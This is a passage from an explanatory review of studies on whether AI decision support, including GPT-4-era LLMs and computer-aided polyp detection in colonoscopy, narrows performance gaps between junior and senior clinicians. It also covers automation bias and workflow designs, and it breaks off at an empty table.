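The LLM closed about four-fifths of the 30-point gap. The remaining 5.7-point gap was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a 4-point lead for the juniors to a 15-point lead for the seniors, so we can't conclude that the juniors had caught up completely.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment compared juniors who had the LLM with seniors who did not. In a hospital where everyone has the tool, the seniors may improve too, and the gap would then close by less than four-fifths. The same caution applies to *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, a 2026 study of brain tumours. With an LLM's suggestions, trainee radiologists included the right diagnosis among their top three in 81.1% of cases, up from 62.5%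 and about the same as the 80.7% that board-certified radiologists achieved without help. The trainees' first choice improved less, from 48.0% to 58.8% correct.

Studies that gave the tool to both junior and senior clinicians have also found larger gains for juniors, but the evidence is limited. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI raised the accuracy of junior pathologists by 12.5 percentage points and that of seniors by 4.4. Only eight pathologists took part, so one or two unusual participants could account for much of the difference.

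*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of CT scans read for lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. With AI, junior readers found an average of 17.4 percentage points more of the nodules across three studies, with an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 31.6 points. Senior readers found 11 points more, but that figure comes from a single study and lies well inside the juniors' range. The definitions also overlap, because one study classed a reader with five years' experience as less experienced and the study of seniors classed another with five years as senior. Singh and colleagues warn that the comparison is not evidence that juniors benefit more.

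Part of the juniors' gain could also come from a lower threshold, in the terms of the economists' model, with no change in skill. A junior who marks more of everything will find more real nodules and send more healthy people for further tests. Four of the five studies that counted false alarms reported more of them with AI, by between 0.05 and 1.86 per scan.

### GPT-4 and its successors

LLMs can advise on almost any case, so we might expect them to help the weakest doctors most. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 50 American physicians, 26 of them attendings (fully qualified doctors) and 24 residents (doctors in training) (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Graders gave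 credit for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The spread of scores was no narrower with GPT-4. The middle half ran from 66% to 87% with it and from 63% to 84% without it, 21 points in both groups.

In Goh and colleagues' trial, residents gained an estimated 3 points from GPT-4 and attendings 0.5, which is consistent with levelling. But the researchers planned the trial to detect an average difference of 8 points. They would have needed about 200 physicians to detect an 8-point difference between the two groups' gains, so the trial is weak evidence both for and against levelling.

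The group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, covered management decisions about which treatments to start, which tests to order and how to weigh the risks. GPT-4 did help in this trial. The 46 physicians who had it scored 43.0% on average, against 35.7% for the 46 who did not, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

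The spread barely changed. The standard deviation of the scores was slightly larger with GPT-4 (17.3 points against 15.5), but the middle half of the scores spanned a slightly narrower range (23.5 points against 25.3). These scores are for single cases, so they mix differences between doctors with differences between cases and could hide a modest narrowing between doctors. A tool can clearly raise the average without changing the spread much.

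The problem has persisted with a newer, better model than GPT-4. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes several of Goh's co-authors, tested GPT-5.4 with 101 American generalists. Each wrote plans for six real questions that doctors had sent to specialists: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked.

AI improved the plans modestly, but physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out useful recommendations the model gave them. When they used the AI, they averaged 1.8 exchanges with it per case. Wu and colleagues estimated that if the physicians had included the good advice they received, the combined answers would have beaten both the physicians and the AI. All participants were attendings, so the trial cannot compare juniors with seniors. But it suggests that even with a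 much stronger model, doctors' gains depend heavily on how much of its advice they take.

### When weaker clinicians gain most

AI decision support is most likely to narrow the gap between clinicians when the weaker ones lack knowledge that the tool can supply, because careful reasoning will not lead someone to a disease they have barely heard of. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 randomised trial with 68 students, is an extreme example. Students with an LLM put the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with an LLM got the diagnosis and none of the others did.

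Qualified doctors can be in the same position when the disease is rare. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) had 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. Before they saw the LLM's output, the blood specialists did significantly better than the other doctors. Afterwards the levels did not differ significantly, which the researchers attribute mainly to the LLM's list of candidate diagnoses. With seven doctors at each level, real differences could have gone undetected, but such a list could plausibly help doctors who had not considered the disease.

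Yang and colleagues found a similar split. The table shows the average scores for each type of case and what share of the gap between juniors and seniors the LLM closed.

| Type of case | Juniors alone | Juniors with LLM | Seniors alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and doses | 59.8 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 94% |
| Blood pressure and circulation | 58.2 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 92% |
| Emergencies | 62.2 | 83.8 | 88.9 | 81% |
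| Keeping the airway open | 66.5 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 48% |

Decisions about doses and circulation depend on facts and calculations that a model can put into words. Yang and colleagues suggest that airway decisions rely more on rapid pattern recognition, which anaesthetists learn by treating patients. Each row covers only five cases, but the gap in airway management remained large and statistically significant after the juniors used the LLM.

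If senior doctors lack the knowledge too, the tool may help both groups and leave the gap between them much as it was. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, from 2026, tested doctors of intermediate and senior rank with and without an LLM. With it, the intermediate doctors' accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% and the seniors' from 58.7% to 83.3%, so the gap shrank only from 16.5 percentage points to 14.5. But the intermediate doctors were wrong 1.4 times as often as the seniors without the LLM and 1.9 times as often with it, so by that measure the gap widened.

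The tool also has to be better than most of its users, because in the simple model clinicians move towards the tool's accuracy. When a tool is better than nearly everyone, as GPT-4 was on Goh's diagnostic cases, nearly all clinicians can gain from it, and how much each gains depends on how readily they accept good advice. If the residents and attendings had simply copied GPT-4's answers, they would have scored about 92% and differed very little, but they did not, so the differences between them remained.

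Doctors have good reason not to follow all of a tool's advice, since even a strong tool is sometimes wrong. When the advice is easy to check, they can accept more of the good advice without accepting all of the bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz. Some radiologists worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

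Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. Seeing only its diagnosis added 5.0 points and seeing a list of possible diagnoses added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning agreed with the model more than 90% of the time when its diagnosis was right and only 30% of the time when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, those who saw a list still agreed with its top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. A list helped doctors who had not thought of a rare blood disease, but it was little help to radiologists, who may have needed reasons to choose between diagnoses they already knew.

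Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage partly because the advice was better. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when judged by the first diagnosis on its list. In cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference, but there were few such cases. The benefits were broadly similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years' experience, and for generalists and specialists. Clearer explanations seem to have raised average performance without narrowing the gap between junior and senior radiologists.

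Checkable advice can help weaker clinicians most only if they are able to check it. Yang and colleagues planted errors in the LLM's advice in 5 of the 20 anaesthesia cases. The juniors noticed only 34% of the wrong doses, 28% of the missing warnings about dangerous treatments and 12.5% of the errors about how long a drug takes to act. A junior who does not know the right dose gains the most from good advice, but is also the least able to notice when the advice is wrong.

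Citations alone do not solve this problem. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology doctors used an LLM that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. When the doctors were wrong and the LLM was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time, almost twice the 34% that Berger and colleagues found across their ten datasets.

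If doctors accept good advice more often, the gaps between them should narrow. The LLM was right in about 87% of the doctors' decisions, and under the simple model, the gap between any two doctors would have shrunk by about 60% if all of them had responded to it as the average one did. But when a doctor was right and the LLM wrongly contradicted them, the doctor gave up the correct answer 35% of the time. This happened in 15 of the 23 cases where the doctor thought a citation supported the LLM's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where the doctor saw no support.

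## Who is misled when the tool is wrong?

The dermatology doctors who gave up correct answers when the LLM contradicted them showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is ignoring a machine's advice when it is right. Automation bias may partly reflect how people take advice from any source. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

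Both mistakes change the spread of quality as well as the average. In the simple model, a tool that is right 80% of the time narrows the gap between two clinicians from 20 points to 15, even if the weaker one accepts all of its wrong advice and the stronger accepts only half. When the tool is right, the weaker clinician is right 75% of the time and the stronger 85%, which narrows the gap to 10 points. When it is wrong, the weaker clinician is never right and the stronger is right 35% of the time, which widens the gap to 35 points.

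Suppose the stronger clinician ignores nine-tenths of the advice that contradicts their own judgment, while the weaker accepts half. They reach 71% and 65%, so the gap shrinks to 6 points, partly because the stronger clinician's patients miss the improvement to 75% that accepting half would have brought. If the roles are reversed, the weaker clinician reaches only 53% and the stronger reaches 75%, so the gap is slightly wider than it was without the tool.

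### Planted errors

In an experiment in Cologne, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

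| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most and least experienced groups differed in accuracy by 2.6 percentage points when the suggestions were right and by 25.7 points when they were wrong. This is close to what the model predicts when weaker clinicians accept more bad advice. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

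Tools in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, as Sánchez points out. If the tool had been wrong once in 20 cases and the radiologists had followed it just as readily, the overall gap between the most and least experienced groups would have been about 4 points. A more serious weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, which the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. The groups might have differed on the 12 cases even without the tool.

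In a Swedish study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students. Participants diagnosed each image without AI, then saw all of them again with invented AI probabilities, which pointed to the wrong diagnosis in three images.

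| Clinical experience | 18 images with right advice: alone → with AI | 3 images with wrong advice: alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| 5 years or less | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Wrong advice lowered every group's score by 15 to 20 points. On those three images, the students were 21 points behind the most experienced doctors before seeing any advice and 19 points behind afterwards. The three images were harder than the rest, and a similar difference in difficulty may explain part of the gap in Cologne.

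Hedman and colleagues conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced doctors, but these doctors gave up about 47% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. The conclusion rests on the ratio of correct answers given up to those kept, which was 0.9 for this group. The students' ratio was 1.4, which means they gave up about 58%. The matching ratio for right advice implies that the most experienced doctors took it about 60% of the time when it contradicted a wrong answer, and the students just under half the time. The students were therefore more willing to follow bad advice and less willing to follow good advice. The AI was wrong on only three images, so these percentages are rough.

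Agreement between the participants also rose, from 0.39 to 0.60 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of this increase came with better diagnoses. But on the three misleading images, average accuracy fell from 41% to 25%, so some participants who had disagreed probably came to make the same mistake.

A tool can also mislead by marking nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and its test set contained unusually many errors.

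### Do gain and risk fall on the same doctors?

If junior doctors gain most from right advice and lose most from wrong advice, a tool's effect on the gap between them and senior doctors depends on how often it is wrong. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, argue that juniors do have the most to gain and the most to lose. They showed 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye 20 chest X-rays, half from patients with a pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that can kill if doctors miss it. The doctors first said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then saw the AI's marking and said whether they would order a CT scan.

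After the AI marked the X-rays, recent graduates' intention to order a scan rose by 25.3 percentage points, compared with 13 to 14 points among more experienced doctors. But on subtle cases, where a pneumothorax is easy to overlook, intention to scan rose most among emergency medicine specialists, by 42.6 points, compared with 36.1 for general practitioners and 26.8 for residents. The AI therefore still influenced experienced doctors, at least on these X-rays.

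General practitioners went from catching 49.9% of subtle cases to 79.7%, and specialists from 62.6% to 92.1%, so the gap between them barely changed, from 12.7 points to 12.4. Cırıl and colleagues counted a case as caught if the doctor either recognised it at first or ordered a scan after the marking, so the rate could not fall. In 30% of the pairs of answers, the doctor's second did not fit the first. When the researchers dropped those pairs, the overall rise in scanning shrank from 18.6 points to 5.1.

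The study provides little evidence about risk, because the AI was right about every X-ray. Cırıl and colleagues base the risk half of their argument on the Cologne experiment.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists in Munich to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, on 20 scans. The radiologists read each scan with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. The three least experienced found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with AI. But the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, while among the three most experienced it rose from 88% to 94%. AI closed the gap between the two groups in missed aneurysms but widened the gap in false alarms from 7 points to 28.

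The fall from 81% to 66% could be due to chance, since each group had only three people. The evidence that false alarms swayed the juniors is firmer. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, they confidently called the artery normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without AI and 21 times with it. The most experienced readers called the artery normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

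Results on other tasks are mixed. In a radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, right feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points both for students and for participants overall, but wrong feedback lowered it more among students (9.6 points) than overall (4.8). *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* covers the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners made the opposite mistake in 16% of cases, reaching a wrong diagnosis despite a correct AI suggestion. Good advice was more likely to correct non-experts than experts. That difference would narrow the gap in accuracy between the two groups, but some of the experts' patients would be misdiagnosed when the AI was right.

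### Does training protect doctors?

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers. Half were offered the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

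Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, scores in the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 19.7 to 30.5 points, so the flawed advice made quality more variable as well as lower. Some of that spread arises because the study mixed good and bad advice within one group.

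All the physicians had taken the course, so, as Sánchez notes, the trial can show that training did not prevent the harm but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Hospitals still have good reason not to rely on a course of this length alone. A course on AI also does not fill gaps in medical knowledge, and would not have taught the junior anaesthetists the right doses.

### Imperfect advice on sepsis

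Experienced doctors can sometimes turn bad advice into a good decision. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool finds 100 similar past patients and recommends the combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs that had the lowest death rate among them. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done, but not for some kinds of complex patient, such as those with abnormal results in many organ systems.

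The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five specialists had already rated every treatment. Each physician handled one case without advice and saw advice on the others in one of three formats.

| Advice | Chose a best-rated treatment | Would have, if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
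| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the formats differed significantly from no advice, though giving a single recommendation did significantly better than showing options to avoid. In the simple model, a tool that is right 31.8% of the time should lower the accuracy of physicians who are right 47.1% of the time, unless they are good at rejecting its mistakes. But these physicians adjusted the advice, which the model leaves out. When the recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, for example keeping the suggested fluids but changing the drugs. These choices were far more often among the best than choices further from the recommendation.

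They were susceptible to automation bias. The share who chose exactly the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

Without advice, the physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same case. Sivaraman and colleagues do not report a matching count for physicians who had advice, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the advice reduced practice variation. The recommendation drew doctors towards a treatment that few had chosen before, which could have made their choices more alike or more varied. The result also does not extend to weaker clinicians, because 92% of the participants had at least five years' experience in intensive care, and adjusting a poor plan requires knowing what is wrong with it.

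### Can a better workflow keep the gain?

One option is to change who assesses the case first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, listed agreements and disagreements, and criticised both sets of diagnoses. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents, to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, while the other group scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards.

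The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than 10 points. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. When the AI went second, scores on those items improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. Both orders produced fewer very low scores, which suggests some narrowing of variation, although each score was for a single case, not a doctor's overall performance. Years of experience made no significant difference.

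Goh's trial had found almost no gain from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases, so the design of the tool seems to matter. Everett and colleagues credit their customised version for the improvement, but their participants also had more experience with LLMs. Only 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in Goh's trial.

Whether the doctor or the AI answers first, the other may copy the answer. Doctors who see the AI's answer first may anchor on it. An AI that receives the doctor's answer first may lose its independence. When it did receive the doctor's answer first, its diagnoses overlapped heavily with the doctor's, and its next steps matched the doctor's completely in 52% of sampled cases, compared with 24% when it went first. A weak doctor could then get their own mistake back with a confident explanation. The software could avoid this by analysing the case before it receives the doctor's answer,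 even if it shows its analysis afterwards.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's does not protect the doctor enough, either. The Swedish participants did this and still gave up more than half of the correct answers that the AI contradicted.

Another option is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. On decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians were right 62% of the time without it and 50% when they saw its predictions. Replacing these predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician restored some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then left more illness untreated than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their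 practice. They may have read the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, but a real system would have to guess which predictions were likely to be wrong.

According to the radiologists' society RSNA, Dratsch suggests showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. In Spitzer's study, radiologists rejected more wrong advice when they could read the model's reasoning. Accountability could backfire, though. Two of the nine Munich readers said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it.

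A well-designed workflow can probably keep much of the gain for weaker clinicians while reducing their exposure to the tool's errors. No experiment here tested weak and strong clinicians, right and wrong advice, and more than one workflow together. Errors that the clinician lacks the knowledge to recognise are the hardest to remove, whether the clinician or the tool assesses the case first. For these, the safest design may be to send disagreements between a junior and the tool to a senior colleague. That is easiest in a large hospital by day. Cırıl and colleagues note that on night shifts in Turkish emergency departments, a general practitioner or a resident may be the only doctor making decisions.

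## What happened when AI entered routine colonoscopy?

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases or stored images. Colonoscopy offers evidence from real patients, and each doctor's skill at it is unusually easy to measure. The doctor guides a flexible camera to the far end of the colon, then draws it back slowly while looking for polyps, growths on the colon wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which are benign but can turn into cancer, and the doctor can usually remove them on the spot. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of a doctor's colonoscopies in which at least one adenoma is found.

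Earlier research in the US Veterans Health Administration found that individual doctors' adenoma detection rates (ADRs) ranged from 13% to 79%. Patients of doctors with low ADRs are more likely to develop interval cancer, which is cancer found between one colonoscopy and the next. Each additional percentage point of ADR is associated with a 3% lower risk, as Hsu, Kuo and colleagues note in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (2026). If that held across a 20-point difference, patients of a doctor with an ADR of 25% would be about 1.8 times as likely to develop interval cancer as patients of a doctor with an ADR of 45%.

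CADe marks suspected polyps on the live video. It can help a doctor notice a polyp on the screen that they would otherwise overlook, but not one behind a fold that the camera never reaches.

### Large gains in early trials

*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 meta-analysis in which Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled 44 randomised trials. Computer-aided detection (CADe) raised the average adenoma detection rate (ADR) from 36.7% to 44.7%. In the trials that gave each patient two colonoscopies in a row to see what the first had missed, CADe cut the share of missed adenomas from 35.3% to 16.1%.

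Other researchers asked whether the devices could raise trainees to the level of experts. In *Effect of real-time computer-aided polyp detection system (ENDO-AID) on adenoma detection*, Lau, Ho and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 856 patients in Hong Kong to colonoscopy with or without CADe and analysed 766 of them. All 22 doctors were trainees. Beginners, who had done fewer than 200 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 60.0% of patients with CADe and 41.9% without. Among trainees who had done 200 to 500, the rates were 56.5% with CADe and 45.5% without.

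Lau and colleagues describe the beginners' relative gain as significantly larger. The beginners gained 7 percentage points more than the others, but the margin of error is about 16 points either way. The beginners also finished ahead of their more experienced colleagues, which suggests that chance played a part.

The title of a smaller Italian study makes a stronger claim, that *Real-time, computer-aided, detection-assisted colonoscopy eliminates differences in adenoma detection rate* (Biscaglia, Cocomazzi and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 45 patients each had two colonoscopies on the same day, the first by a trainee with CADe and the second by an expert without it. The trainees found adenomas in 17 patients and the experts in 18. But no trainee worked without CADe, so the study cannot show that there was a difference to eliminate. Like the comparison of junior and senior anaesthetists,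 it also leaves open what happens when everyone has the tool. The researchers excluded seven patients because the trainee had trouble completing the examination, and such trouble is one way trainees differ from experts.

The pooled evidence suggests that inexperienced doctors gain about as much from AI as doctors in general. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026), Altal, Jadallah and colleagues combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that CADe raised ADR by 6.9 percentage points. This was a relative increase of 17%, compared with 21% in Soleymanjahi's 44 trials. Within the five trials, the benefit did not rise or fall steadily with experience, which ranged from complete novices to independent doctors with nearly 2,000 colonoscopies. In *Artificial intelligence and colonoscopy experience*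 (2022), Repici, Maselli and colleagues compared non-experts with experts and also concluded that experience plays only a minor role.

### Clinics where the gain disappeared

Doctors in a trial know which colonoscopies use the device and what the researchers hope to find, so they may look harder when it is on. Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance*, tried to measure the device's effect without that incentive. In 2022 Stanford's health system installed CADe in its largest outpatient unit for three months, with only the usual start-up training. The doctors switched it on in 97% of eligible colonoscopies. The 24 doctors in the analysis had an ADR of 40.1% during those months, compared with 41.8% in the same number of colonoscopies beforehand.

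Ladabaum and colleagues had expected doctors with low detection rates to benefit most, but the device did not substantially reduce the differences between low and high performers. They suggest that some doctors may have dismissed polyps that the device did not mark, and that others may have examined the colon wall less thoroughly because they trusted the device to catch what they missed.

The Stanford study could have missed a useful gain. The odds ratio for finding an adenoma there, compared with five other units that had no devices, was 1.14, where 1 means no effect, with an uncertainty range of 0.83 to 1.56. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a randomised trial with experienced doctors at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, could also have missed a useful gain. Among its 497 patients, ADR was 38.4% with CADe and 37.7% without, with a margin of error of nearly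 9 points. The Hospitalist reports that a trial in American community clinics also found no significant difference.

One result points to harm. The veterans' hospital in Palo Alto, California, was part of the community trial, but the US Food and Drug Administration required the device's maker to exclude it from the main study because its four doctors already had ADRs above 40%. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported the hospital's results separately in *Evaluation of computer aided detection during colonoscopy among Veterans*. ADR was 68.5% with CADe and 80.0% without it, and the doctors found an average of 1.79 adenomas per colonoscopy with CADe and 2.53 without it.

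Three of the four doctors had lower detection rates with the device. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was 15 points without it and 27 with it, but each doctor did only 19 to 41 colonoscopies in each group, so much of that difference could be chance. The trial also ended at 244 patients, after the company withdrew its support. Still, the overall drop in detection was statistically significant (p = 0.041), which raises the possibility that CADe distracts doctors who are already good at finding polyps.

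### The Veterans Health Administration study

A much larger study then tested CADe in the Veterans Health Administration, which includes the Palo Alto hospital. In late 2022 the administration bought more than 100 GI Genius devices. It could not afford enough for every medical centre, so it allocated them to randomly selected ones, according to MedPath's trial registry entry, *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*. A summary of a 2025 talk by Dominitz, the gastroenterologist who led the evaluation, adds that the programme prioritised facilities with lower ADRs and a wide geographic spread. The selection may therefore have favoured weaker facilities, but the two groups' starting ADRs were only about a point apart.

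The devices arrived between October 2022 and February 2023. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) assigned each control facility a random date to compare the periods before and after in both groups. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

| Facilities | Doctors | Colonoscopies before | Colonoscopies after | ADR before | ADR after |
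|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with CADe | 269 | 71,594 | 35,399 | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| 97 without | 547 | 151,792 | 75,415 | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The adenoma detection rate rose by 4.2 percentage points at the facilities with devices and fell by 0.7 at the others, a difference of about 5 points. After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and facilities, the odds ratio was 1.22, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 1.28. The ranges from Stanford and the seven-hospital trial both include a gain of this size, so those studies are consistent with it. The Palo Alto result conflicts with it, most likely because of chance or some difference between the two devices.

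The 5 points measure the effect of having a device in the room, because the records did not show when doctors switched it on. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 doctors at the device facilities, in which roughly three in four said they switched it on for over 80% of their screening or follow-up colonoscopies. Because doctors did not always use the device, the gain per colonoscopy with it on may be somewhat larger. Half of the surveyed doctors thought it gave too many false alarms, but doctors with the device did not remove significantly more harmless tissue or take significantly longer over the inspection than doctors without it.

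Many doctors who benefited did not notice. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that 40% of the surveyed doctors perceived no effect on their own adenoma detection rate (ADR) and 46% perceived only a slight improvement. A gain of 5 percentage points means finding adenomas in one more patient out of every 20, which few doctors would notice without counting.

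### Did the gap between doctors close?

Dominitz and his colleagues sorted doctors into fifths by their starting ADR and found improvement in every fifth, with no link between the starting rate and the size of the effect. Even doctors who began above 65% improved. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that he had expected doctors with low ADRs to gain most. The gain also did not vary significantly with specialty, sex or years since qualifying.

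This comparison is more trustworthy than most in earlier sections because it compares doctors with and without the device within each fifth, so regression to the mean cannot be mistaken for an effect of CADe. But each fifth contains only about 50 doctors with the device, so a modest difference between fifths could have gone undetected.

If the odds ratio were 1.22 for every doctor, the spread between doctors would barely change. A doctor who starts at 30% would rise to 34.3% and one who starts at 70% to 74.0%, narrowing the gap from 40 percentage points to 39.7.

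In the study, CADe reduced the number of doctors below a minimum standard without clearly narrowing the gap between the weakest and the strongest. Among doctors who began below 40%, 55% of those with devices reached 40% or more afterwards, compared with 20% of those without. The 20% reflects regression to the mean, and perhaps some real improvement from other causes. The other 35 percentage points are probably an effect of the device, unless the doctors in the control group happened to start much further below 40%. But a tool that raises everyone's rate by 5 points will move many doctors past any fixed threshold near their starting rate and leave the gaps between doctors unchanged.

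The gap between facilities changed differently from the gap between clinicians. The devices put the 42 of 139 facilities that received them 3.8 points ahead of the others, after they had been 1.1 points behind. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy devices for all its facilities, which should remove most of that difference. The benefit was similar for men and women, for patients of different races and ethnicities, and for rural and urban patients, so CADe probably did little to change the gaps between those groups. Older patients gained slightly more.

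The study's abstract does not report the variance between doctors or between facilities, which is the most direct measure of spread. One stated aim of a Danish trial, *Adenoma Detection Rate in Artificial Intelligence-assisted Colonoscopy*, was to reduce variability between doctors, a rare aim in this field. ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the trial as completed.

Smaller studies allow a rough comparison of weaker and stronger doctors, but their results conflict. The Taiwanese trial by Hsu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,457 patients at four hospitals with high ADRs and analysed 1,356. Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues (2026), in *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy*, compared seven doctors in Melbourne before and after their hospital introduced CADe. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* made the same comparison for three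 doctors at a rural American hospital. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* compared two doctors with low ADRs and two with high ADRs at a single centre.

| Setting | Weaker doctors: ADR without → with CADe | Stronger doctors: ADR without → with CADe | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
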